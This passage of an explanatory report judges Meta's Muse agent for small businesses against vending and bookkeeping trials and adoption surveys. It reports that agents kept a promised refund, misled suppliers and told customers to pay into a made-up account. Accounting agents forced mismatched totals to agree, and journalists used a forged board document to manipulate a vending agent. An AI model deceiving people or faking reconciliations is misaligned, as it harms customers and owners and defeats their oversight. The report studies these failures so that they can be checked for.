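Other companies have gone further than Meta and let an agent run a whole business, although a very small one. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial that Anthropic ran in spring 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. For about a month, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people did the physical work.

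The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius didn't take the offer. It bought metal cubes as a novelty and sold them for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a vending business.

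In December 2025, Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared in a second phase, which used newer models and better tools. Much of the improvement came from new procedures. Claudius now had to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them, which led to higher prices and more realistic delivery estimates.

Anthropic also had another AI agent act as Claudius's chief executive. It reduced the number of discounts, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. This is a reason not to rely on one AI model to correct another's business judgement. Meta doesn't use Sentinel for this, so the owner has to do it.

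The Wall Street Journal put a version of Claudius in its newsroom that same year. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) describes how journalists talked it into giving away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and used a forged board document against its AI boss. The machine ended more than $1,000 in the red. Journalists trying to break a machine are unusually difficult customers, but most shops eventually get a customer who pushes for a discount.

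Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the task, Vending-Bench 2, which makes it easier to compare models. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, deal with late deliveries and pay a daily fee. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

| Test | Model | Who supervised | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
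| Project Vend, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Nobody approved routine decisions | About $1,000 fell to under $800 |
| Project Vend, second phase, reported December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, later 4.5 | Partly another AI agent | Few weeks with a loss |
| Vending-Bench 2, November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Nobody | $500 grew to about $5,500 |
| Vending-Bench 2, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Nobody | $500 grew to about $8,000 |

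The best score rose by almost half in three months, and stronger models have come out since February. Even so, the best score was well below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn in the year.

Opus 4.6 earned some of its money in ways an owner might not like. Andon Labs found that it promised a customer a refund, then decided to keep the money. It also misled suppliers to get better prices. Someone who looked only at the final balance would have called this a success, so a test of Muse should also check what Muse promised people.

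### Tests on office work and bookkeeping

Muse does more document work than vending-machine management. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen et al., 2026) tested agents on 480 office tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agents had to find the right information among a project's files and messages, then produce the kind of work a client would pay for. In January 2026 the best model completed 24% of the tasks on its first attempt.

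That figure is almost a year old, and current models would probably do much better. The tasks were also harder than most of what a florist needs. But for both those tasks and Muse's growth plans, the agent has to work out which files matter before it can start.

*Can LLMs Do Accounting?* (2025), a test by the accounting company Penrose, is closer to the bookkeeping a small firm does. AI agents closed a real software company's accounts month by month for a year. The best agents came close to a human accountant's figures in the first few months. Their errors then built up, because each month began with the balances from the month before. When the totals didn't match, some agents used unrelated transactions to make them agree.

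A bookkeeper would recognise this trick. It is worse than leaving a visible gap, because it makes the books look finished. Foroudian writes that Muse can't close the books, which would avoid the worst of the problem. A smaller risk remains if it can mark expenses as reconciled, and an owner who allows this should check a few of the matches against the invoices each month.

### How much of this applies to Muse

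The agents in these tests mostly acted alone, while Muse writes drafts for the owner to approve. This should prevent some of the failures. If Claudius had needed a person's permission to sell the metal cubes below cost, that person would probably have noticed the loss, provided the request showed what Claudius had paid for them.

Approval wouldn't have helped with the soft drink, because Claudius failed to act and would have had nothing to submit. Nor would it have caught the missing refund. An owner would approve an email promising a customer her money back, but the agent wouldn't send a second request when it failed to pay. To catch this kind of failure, the owner has to keep a list of open promises and unanswered offers, or ask Muse for one.

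Muse also runs on Meta's models, while those in the table are from Anthropic and Google, so the dollar amounts can't be used to estimate how Muse would do. The improvement between tests is more relevant because it came partly from better models and partly from better tools and procedures, all of which Meta can improve.

Muse also starts with some advantages over Claudius, which began with an empty fridge and no customers. Muse can draw on years of a firm's orders. It also deals less with the public, because Meta Business Agent handles most customers' messages. Fewer customers should therefore try to talk it into a discount, unless the owner gives it the sort of permission that Robb did.

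### Whether small firms need it

Hale asked in a headline whether anyone would need the product. Official surveys give this doubt some support, because most firms were not using AI in 2025. *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (Statistics Canada, 2025) found that 12.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the year to the second quarter of 2025. In the United States, a Census Bureau business survey put the share at roughly 18% around the end of that year.

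Both figures predate Muse, and use was growing quickly. Canada's share had doubled from 6.1% a year earlier. The American figure also depends on the wording of the question. It had been about 10% until the Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, instead of only in producing goods or services. A baker who used AI only to write emails could truthfully have answered yes only to the new question.

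Both surveys also leave out people who have no employees, such as a plumber who works alone. They measure whether firms use AI, not whether they need it. In an earlier analysis of the American survey, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), Bonney and colleagues found that firms with no plans to use AI mostly thought it didn't apply to their business. Some were surely right, but others may have been thinking of robots or chatbots and might answer differently about a tool that checks the electricity bill.

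The argument that small companies need Muse is that their owners are short of time. Owners such as the grocer in Meta's launch material clearly are, and they can rarely afford an office assistant.

Supporters would therefore have to show a lasting net saving. To test this fairly, researchers could recruit 200 owners who want Muse, give it to a random half, and have the rest wait three months. Both groups would log their office hours, including time spent on approvals, and an accountant would check a sample of the books for mistakes. If the owners with Muse saved three hours a week and made no more mistakes than the others, the doubt about the need for Muse would look weak.

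Sceptics would need stronger evidence than low use in 2025, such as evidence that owners who connected their accounts had stopped using Muse by the third month, or that it saved too little time to notice. They could also show that owners did just as well with an assistant they already had, such as ChatGPT or Claude connected to the same shop, which would mean that small firms needed an AI agent but not Meta's in particular.

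Meta could provide part of the answer without running an experiment by publishing how many firms still use a connected business account after three months and how often owners approve Muse's drafts unchanged. The approval rate would mean little if owners had stopped reading the drafts.
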